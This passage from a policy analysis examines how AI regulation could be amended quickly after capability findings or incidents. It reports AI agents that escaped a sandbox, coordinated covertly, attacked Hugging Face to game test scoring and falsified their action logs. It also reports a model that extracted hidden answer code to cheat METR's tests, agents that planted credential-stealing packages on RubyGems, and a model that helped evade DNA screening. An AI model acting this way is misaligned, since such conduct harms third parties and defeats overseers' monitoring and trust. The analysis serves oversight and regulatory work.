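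The Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and would have to review them at least once a year. But section 3 of the July text requires every regulation under the bill to follow the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure in section 553 of title 5. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls this rulemaking power "narrow".

Section 553 also contains the good cause exception, so the Under Secretary could try to issue an interim rule requiring every framework to include a test for attacks on industrial equipment. The exclusivity clause could invalidate the rule. To show good cause, the Under Secretary would have to prove that the danger was serious and urgent. The stronger the proof, the more the rule would look like a restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk, which only section 8 allows. A court might decide that the clause covers only action against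 named developers, but anyone challenging the rule would be sure to cite the clause.

Extending coverage is even harder. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but the bill includes no explicit power to lower them, even though the same section requires the Under Secretary to allow for advances in efficiency, which let developers build dangerous models with less computation. Congress would have to pass a new law to bring such models under the rules. Even an increase cannot take effect until 180 days after publication.

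The government could restrict Alder's model on the day it learned of the danger, but it would ordinarily need months to require every developer to test for the ability before release.

The July bill would also have blocked the faster route of state legislation by barring states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. These are the main subjects of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The revised bill does not override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. But it sets no binding safety standards, so an emergency amendment would have little to tighten at the federal level.

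### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

The SAFE AI Act, which began as an outline, is now a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

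The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

This proposal comes much closer to a rule that officials could tighten as dangers emerge. The Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but the problem is that most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the median pace of 2026, a leading lab would release about 11 frontier models in that time. Writing good standards and hiring evaluators takes time, but Congress could let CAISI apply a short list of interim tests in the first few months.

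Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act officials must find a danger to stop a release. Under a licensing system, the regulator could presumably respond to the discovery about Alder's model by asking Birch for evidence about industrial equipment before approving its next release, without rewriting any rule. Drug regulators apply what they learn from one product to another in the same way. The drawback is that harmless models also have to wait for approval, and a regulator with too few experts could delay every release.

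### California's recommendations

On 18 November, California published recommendations for strengthening its AI law, drawn up by a state agency with advice from four outside experts. The Legislature and the next governor will decide whether to act on them, since they are not a bill and Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposals. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would need independently verified procedures for shutting down their models. This revives an idea from SB 1047 that the newer state bills had dropped.

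A mechanism for switching off a widely used model is also a new target for attackers. Someone who stole the right credentials or impersonated a state official could cut off every business that relied on the model. The risk is smaller if officials can only send an order, which the company authenticates and at least two of its employees carry out. That would delay a shutdown by some minutes, which seems reasonable. Whoever verifies the procedure should test both whether it works and whether an outsider can trigger it.

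The recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Unlike a shutdown order, a cap on all developers would change the general rule. Compliance would be difficult to measure, because a company could have one employee approve thousands of a model's design decisions and claim that a human was still involved. The state would need to define human input by how much the employee actually reviews.

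California's plan could allow fast amendments if the Legislature let an agency set the baseline standards, because the agency could use the state's emergency procedure. If the standards were written into the statute, the Legislature would have to pass every change itself, as it does now with SB 53.

### Orders and amendments compared

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop a model | How the general rule could change |
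|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | Secretary of Commerce, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Notice and comment; officials can raise coverage thresholds but not lower them |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Secretary of Commerce, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Government sets standards, but most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | A new regulator, by refusing approval | Regulator could consider a new danger at the next approval |
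| California's recommendations | Advice to the Legislature | The state, in an emergency | Within about two weeks, if an agency sets the standards |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint | Advocacy proposal | Senior federal officials, for 72 hours without a court | Fixed review cycle |

Congress could narrow the gap in the FRONTIER Act by adding a clause for cases where the Secretary restricts a model because of an ability that other models may share. The clause would let the Under Secretary apply the same safeguard to every frontier developer for 90 days and take comments during that time. It would have to exempt this temporary rule from section 8's exclusivity. It should also require evidence that at least one other developer's model has the ability, since a flaw found in only one developer's model would not justify burdening the others.

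## Capability findings as triggers

A temporary rule for all frontier developers needs evidence that their models share a dangerous ability, and that evidence usually comes from tests. A capability finding lets officials start a revision before anyone gets hurt. But results depend heavily on how the tests are run, so a regulator who sees only the score could easily act too early or too late.

### How testers reach a finding

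Suppose the university team reports that Alder's model took over a simulated water plant in three of ten attempts. The regulator should first ask what the task was, since a plant with ordinary defences is a much harder target than one in which the team planted a weakness. She needs to know the exact version of the model, because a later one may be far more capable. She should also ask what tools the model had and how many tokens (fragments of text) it could read and write, because a model that fails with few tokens may succeed with more.

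She then needs to know whether the model's safeguards were on. If they were, the result shows what an ordinary customer could do, and a worrying result supports restricting the product. If they were off, it shows what someone could do with stolen weights or a successful jailbreak, and a worrying result mainly supports stricter protection of the weights. The difference between the two can be large. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

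Ten attempts are also a small sample. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. Even a modest rate can be dangerous. If the model succeeds 30% of the time and an attacker can try ten times without alerting anyone, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A test with no successes can also mislead, because a model that succeeds one time in five will fail all ten attempts in about 11% of such tests.

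The last step is to compare the result with those of experts or earlier models. Three successes would matter much less if last year's models performed equally well. The June dispute over Fable 5 was largely about a comparison of this kind, which Anthropic published only after the order.

### The UK's cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first time a model completed a range, in April 2026. The range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos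 Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

The network was an easy target because nobody defended it and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The model failed on Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment, but it got stuck among the office computers, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment.

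AISI tested a newer version in May and did much better with it, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In December it published results from a third range, Zero Energy:

| Published | Model | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
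| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Anthropic had given the stronger "newer version" to its partners on 7 April, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI. Partners had therefore been using it for five weeks before AISI published its scores. A regulator who relied on the April test would have underestimated the model already in use.

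### The December results

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, the range had no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI had expected it to remain difficult for much longer, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

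Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median success cost $168 and took just over 15 hours, compared with $429 and nearly 43 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The headline figure comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which implies a true success rate of at least about 74% under these conditions. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

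The conditions favoured the models in some ways. OpenAI's hacking safeguards were off, and no security team was watching the network. AISI also set up the range incorrectly, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. They still had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will separately test attacks from outside and from a foothold.

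The setup error weakens the evidence that these models can break into a company from the internet. It has much less effect on the evidence that they can take over a hardened network once inside, where many real attacks get difficult. The range was also smaller than most company networks, so the models had less to search but also fewer weaknesses to find. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test cannot show the upper limit of a model's ability.

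Other testers had found a similar jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed most of the challenges, so a perfect record on one range does not mean that a model can break into anything.

These results are most relevant to rules for protecting model weights. AISI tested the models without safeguards, as a thief would use them, and the median cost of a success was less than a night in many hotels. SB 53 sets no minimum security standard, so a developer could keep such a model behind weak defences as long as it described them accurately.

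### How far Mythos ran ahead of the trend

A finding's urgency depends partly on whether lawmakers could have expected it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they were looking at scores for the early version of Mythos Preview. Both models also scored near the maximum on many older benchmarks, which hid the difference.

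Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw it already knows about. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 major organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free usage for this work, so more searching could explain much of the rise. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

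This distinction affects which rule needs changing. If attackers can exploit known flaws faster, the outdated rule is probably a deadline for installing patches. CISA shortened its deadlines for the most urgent flaws in June. If models find many more unknown flaws, software companies may instead need help checking and fixing them.

AISI's own forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The first rate amounts to nearly threefold growth in a year and the second to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. Thresholds based on the November forecast and reviewed annually would have relied on an outdated estimate after about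 three months.

### When a revision should have begun

The April result was enough to start a review because it was the first time a model had completed an entire simulated attack that would take a person 20 hours. The result did not justify a temporary rule, because only one developer, Anthropic, had a model with this ability, and it had already restricted access to the model.

By mid-May the case was much stronger. GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish a range, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains were not limited to one model family. The stronger version of Mythos Preview had also finished both ranges. A regulator could then have justified requiring every frontier developer to run an agreed hacking test before release and share the result in confidence. This would have put little burden on developers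 and given officials evidence on whether they needed a stricter rule.

Officials could have considered a stricter rule in August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI rates dangerous abilities as High or, above that, Critical. A model reaches Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The rule could have required all developers to vet customers who wanted model versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI now does this, so the rule would mainly have affected its competitors.

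AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November with a Critical rating, and AISI published its results on 1 December. AISI's findings support the rating, but a trigger that depended on their publication would have gone off two weeks after the release.

The evidence of actual harm is more mixed. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access and exploiting familiar weaknesses. A rule for frontier developers would not have stopped anyone from using an open model,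 though vetting customers might have made it harder to resell access.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons mostly measure knowledge and planning, because nobody can safely test whether it helps a novice make a real one. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on difficult virology questions, compared with 21.6% for experts. SecureBio found no distinct step change from the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which had scored only about three points lower and did better on some other biology tests.

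A trigger set at expert level would therefore have gone off before GPT-6.2 Astra existed. It would be more useful to ask whether a model can do something earlier models could not. In one exploratory test, Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). A breakthrough on such a task would be more worrying than a few more points on a written exam.

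SecureBio's most important finding was about safeguards. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, and one test asks a model to help evade this screening. When OpenAI turned off the separate classifiers that block such requests, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests, while previous models had refused them all. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October. A week later OpenAI supplied updated versions, including one that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

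Fixing that flaw took no order or new rule, but the flaw exposed a weakness in any rule that only requires the finished product to refuse dangerous requests. The product would have passed because its classifiers blocked everything, yet someone who got past them would have met almost no resistance from the model itself. With all biological safeguards removed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on evading the screening. That score is also a reason to review the rules for DNA suppliers, because those rules rely on the screening working.

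OpenAI gives biology and chemistry a single rating, which is High for GPT-6.2 Astra. A new ability to help with chemical weapons might not change that rating, so a regulator should ask for separate results for each.

### Autonomous action and AI research

METR, an independent testing group, measures how well models work on their own. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. In June it tried to do this for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) concluded that its estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating.

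A regulator with a trigger based on task length would have had no reliable number to use. The cheating was still a useful signal, because a model that exploits flaws in a test environment may also try to escape one. Within weeks, OpenAI's agents had escaped a sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR's result did not predict the attack, but it would have justified asking OpenAI how it contained its agents. Rules that apply only after release are inadequate for this danger. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's summary before publication, which is a poor arrangement for evidence that might lead to regulation.

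Public evidence about automated AI research depends even more on the developer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra High, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol fell below that level. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, High meant that the model helped as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

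A model that speeds up AI research could make a fixed review cycle too slow, because the next model may arrive sooner than the drafters expected. It could also speed up improvements in algorithms and so make computation thresholds outdated sooner. A High rating for this capability should start a review of both the cycle and the thresholds. The rating alone would not justify a temporary limit on research, because faster research is not yet a danger that a particular safeguard could reduce.

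### An ability that no list foresaw

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

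On 5 December the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

This finding fits badly into the usual categories. Company thresholds for hacking describe attacks on computer systems, while a weakness in cryptography may lie in the mathematics that many systems share. A software company can patch its own program, but replacing a widely used encryption method could take years. No benchmark could have tested directly for the discovery, because designing one would have required already knowing the weakness.

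A trigger should include a general clause for any ability that could cause serious harm and that existing duties do not address. Officials could use it to start a confidential review within a day. If the review confirmed the danger, a temporary rule could require every frontier developer that finds such a weakness to tell the government privately and restrict access to the details. OpenAI and Anthropic did both voluntarily, but other companies might not.

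A compulsory pause would be harder to justify. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause would also delay work on replacements, and the public knows too little about these weaknesses to judge whether they were serious enough to justify that delay.

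### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | When officials can have it | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | Does not show what a model can do | Deciding which developers must test |
| Benchmark score | Once testers have the model | Covers only the abilities someone chose to test | Starting a review |
| Company risk threshold | Before release, if the company shares it | The company defines and applies it | Starting a review |
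| Expert judgement | As soon as experts see the evidence | Hard for developers to predict | Dangers that no test covers |
| Spread to cheap or open models | Usually after release | Too late to contain the ability | Strengthening defences |

Training computation is a poor trigger for an emergency. The two versions of Mythos Preview were presumably on the same side of every legal threshold, although one was much better at hacking. The measure also excludes the computation a model uses while it runs, which made a large difference on AISI's ranges. Officials can better use training computation to decide in advance which models to examine.

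Company thresholds use more evidence than a single score, but a law that attached costly duties to a Critical rating would give companies a reason to rate their models lower. Officials could weaken this incentive by also letting an outside tester's finding trigger a review. Expert judgement can be wrong too, as AISI's expectations for Zero Energy showed.

Falling costs are an early sign that a capability is spreading. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by 61% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about eleven weeks apart. Once anyone can download a model with the same ability, restricting the leading companies does little good, so the government should put more effort into patching and other defences.

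Each kind of evidence can produce a false positive. Cheating can inflate a score, and a planted weakness can make an attack look easier than it would be in practice. Testers can also miss a real danger if they use too small a budget, an old version of the model, or a model that refuses to attempt the task. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

### From a finding to a temporary rule

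Developers have to do little during a review beyond answering questions, so fairly weak evidence should be enough to start one. A model's first complete success at a dangerous task would qualify, as would a developer saying it cannot rule out that a model has reached the developer's own highest capability threshold. Officials should have a deadline for deciding what to do next, or the review could outlast the models it concerns.

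Before officials issue a temporary rule, a second team should repeat the capability finding on a known version of the model, with the test conditions recorded. Officials should also show that at least two developers' models have the capability, or that others will probably have it before an ordinary rule could take effect. They also need a safeguard that would reduce the danger, since otherwise the rule would burden developers without protecting anyone.

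The Zero Energy result alone would not meet this standard, because both models that solved the range came from OpenAI and AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on it. It would justify asking OpenAI to show that its weights are secure, and testing its competitors' best models immediately. If one of those models also solved the range, a temporary security standard for every developer with a model that can do so would be reasonable, even if nobody had yet used such a model in an attack.

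## Incidents as triggers

Tests cover only the dangers someone thought to look for. An incident can reveal others, but officials can respond only if they hear about it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, and California's law on reporting AI incidents did not require OpenAI to tell the state.

### What developers must report

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a developer whose model poses a systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". The Code of Practice adds fixed deadlines for the companies that sign it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead require reports of critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically.

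| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Theft of model weights | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Only if it causes death or injury | Same as SB 53 |
| Loss of control | Only if it leads to a listed harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | Only if it causes death or injury | Same as SB 53 |
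| A model deceives its developer | Not listed | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 |
| Other harm | Death, or serious harm to health, property, the environment, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours |

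Suppose Alder discovers that a thief has copied its model's weights, but nobody has yet used them to cause harm. If Alder has signed the Code, it must tell the AI Office within five days. The Commission's guidelines treat the copying of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. In California and New York, Alder has no duty to report the theft until it causes a death or injury, which would be too late for the government to warn water companies.

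The reports can be very short. SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. LawAI notes that the law gives the state's Office of Emergency Services no power to demand a follow-up.

### The attack on Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account of what followed. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and unintentionally gave some of them impossible tasks. On 8 July, agents that were meant to be isolated from one another began communicating on a shared message board. On 11 July, hundreds of them began attacking Hugging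 Face, and the activity wound down the next day as many of the agents' runs ended.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, and others ran on an internal model that it did not intend to release.

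METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scoring worked so they could get a passing score on the impossible tasks. Agents joined even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents falsified part of the record of their actions. The falsification was small in scale, but it is a serious problem for regulators, who would rely on such records to reconstruct an incident.

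METR's investigation had a narrow scope. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's response. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

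### Why the laws barely applied

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the category for deception could apply. That category requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and thereby shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

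Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably met the first two conditions but doubt it met the third, because the damage was limited. They also object that a developer may need to investigate an incident before it can tell whether these conditions apply, even though reports are meant to produce that information. For example, the evidence of falsified transcripts strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, but METR published it more than a month after the attack.

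State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right, because that bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But OpenAI could have disputed the increase in risk under SB 1047 too.

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, though it is unclear whether the AI Act required this. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but this seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, and LawAI argues that this covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. However, the guidelines do not bind companies or courts. LawAI also thinks the whole incident fell under the Act because it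 involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on the market. An attack by unreleased models alone might not be reportable.

OpenAI's other incidents show how little guidance the European definition gives. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company filed no formal report. Its agents also took over a dormant German wiki for two months and passed messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI did file a report on the wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, although nobody has shown that the takeover caused measurable harm. The Commission would not say when the report arrived.

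### What the rules were missing

LawAI has proposed amendments to SB 53 that would close most of these gaps. Developers would have to report when unreleased weights are stolen, when a model circumvents its developer's controls, and when a model carries out an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not harm results. Developers can observe these events, so they would not have to judge whether catastrophic risk had increased. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including internal ones and those trained with less computation than the legal threshold. The public does not know whether OpenAI's internal model was above that threshold.

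LawAI's proposal would also let the Office of Emergency Services add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation. This change matters most for emergency amendment because the office could then use California's emergency procedure and act in about two weeks. The proposal would also let the office compel records and testimony, and send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness.

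Better reporting would not have prevented the attack. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for isolating agents during a test or for monitoring them, and a report would have reached the state only after the agents had escaped.

### Which incidents should change a rule

The harm an incident caused is a poor guide to whether the rules need changing. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, but the same behaviour could have been far more damaging if the agents had broken into a hospital. Officials should consider the harm that was reasonably likely as well as the harm that occurred. They should not assume the worst imaginable outcome, because almost any software failure could then justify an emergency amendment.

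Similar incidents at several developers are stronger evidence than a single incident that the general rule is at fault. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. One company's carelessness might explain one breakout, but three suggest that the industry's usual precautions do not work on current models. The three cases still need to be compared, since similar breakouts can have different causes.

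An incident also matters more if it defeats a safeguard that the law relies on. European and American reporting rules depend on developers noticing what their models do, but Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion into its systems, and outside researchers discovered the takeover of the German wiki. Shorter reporting deadlines would not have sped up detection in either case, because the deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. LawAI would add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

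The speed of an incident affects which measures are useful. More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message, and the attack on Hugging Face had largely ended four days after that message. A 15-day deadline is adequate for evidence that will inform a new rule, but far too long for warning the next target. A better requirement would be a brief notice within a day and the details after engineers have contained the problem.

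Finally, officials should ask whether anyone can undo the harm. Hugging Face could shut out the agents and replace its passwords, but nobody could have recalled a model's weights if the agents had spread copies of them. The risk of irreversible harm justifies a temporary rule on weaker evidence, because waiting for better evidence could make the rule useless.

### Enforcement or amendment

An alarming incident can happen even when the rule is adequate. Suppose the law requires Alder's identity check, and an attacker uses Alder's model to cut off a town's water. If an Alder manager had switched off the check to win more customers, the rule was adequate and the regulator should enforce it. If the check worked as the law requires but accepted a stolen passport, Birch's check probably has the same weakness, and the regulator should amend the rule.

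An incident shows that a rule needs amendment if it would still have happened, or stayed hidden, had the developer fully complied. A California official said that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face, so the state's reporting rule needed amendment. The RubyGems case is less clear because the European duty is ambiguous. The AI Office could resolve most of the ambiguity by revising its guidelines, without a vote in Parliament, and then enforce the clarified duty. If a developer disagreed, the courts would make the final decision.

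Other conduct may call for enforcement. On 16 November California sued OpenAI under its law against unfair and unlawful business practices. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's unproven allegations that OpenAI deceived the public and responded to subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted documents. Even if the state wins, other developers will have no new duty to report an escape.

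Legislators can amend a rule while a company is on trial for breaking it, but the company may cite the amendment as proof that the old rule did not cover its conduct. They can reduce this risk by stating that the new text does not settle what the old text meant. They should not wait for the verdict, which could take years. If several companies break the same rule, officials should also ask whether compliance is practical, as TSA had to do with its pipeline directive.

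California has been slow to amend its reporting rule, even though OpenAI, the company responsible for the attack, supports a change. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The Legislature's session ended on 31 August without a new definition of a critical safety incident. On 18 September, the governor ordered a state agency to recommend one (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The recommendations came out on 18 November, about four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but the law's definition hasn't changed.

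An emergency amendment to the reporting rule would have been justified by the end of July. Three developers had disclosed escapes, the rule's existing definition plainly did not cover them, and a short notice to the state would have been a small burden. The case for an immediate standard on isolating agents was weaker, because nobody outside the companies yet knew which precautions had failed. Officials could first have ordered each developer to explain its precautions, then written a standard after comparing the answers.

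### Near misses

A near miss can reveal the same weakness as a disaster without causing the same damage. If Alder's agents had escaped their test environment and an engineer had disconnected them before they reached another company, containment would still have failed. Regulators would have learned about it only if Alder told them.

The European rules treat near misses as supporting evidence. The Commission's reporting template asks for data on them, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but it is unclear whether a near miss alone requires a report. LawAI thinks a near miss should require one if it indicates a material increase in systemic risk. For California, LawAI proposes that developers report near misses and anything else they believe bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. Relying on the developer's own belief avoids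 punishing a company for an honest mistake, but makes it hard to prove that a company's silence was dishonest.

A duty to report every near miss could overwhelm officials with trivial cases. Models often try to cheat on tests, and most attempts fail harmlessly. A more useful rule would require an individual report when an agent gets past a safeguard meant to contain it, and a quarterly count of attempts that the safeguard stopped. A sudden rise in the count would be a reason to ask questions even if every attempt had failed.

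Employees and contractors may see near misses that a company prefers not to report. But SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover freelancers, temporary workers or outside partners, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An outside tester who saw an agent escape could therefore lose work for reporting it to the state.

### Counting incidents

California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the company ran. Eighty failures in 1,000 tests would be 8%, while 80 in a million would be 0.008%. The count also depends on how incidents are defined. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, or as 700 if each agent counts separately.

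A developer that reports no incidents may have run fewer tests or looked less carefully. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers had disclosed no escapes, and Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. Even if a company accurately reports no escapes in 100 tests, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Regulators should ask for the number of tests, the number of agents and the detection methods along with any count of incidents.

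Independent investigators could provide better figures. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to be able to rerun the models involved, interview staff and search training data for similar events. The search would help show whether an incident was isolated or had happened many times unnoticed.

Trends in cyberattacks have a similar problem. More than 100,000 software flaws had entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported that month. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to roughly 1,400 in 2026. Attackers have had less time to exploit the newest flaws, so the share for 2026 may rise.

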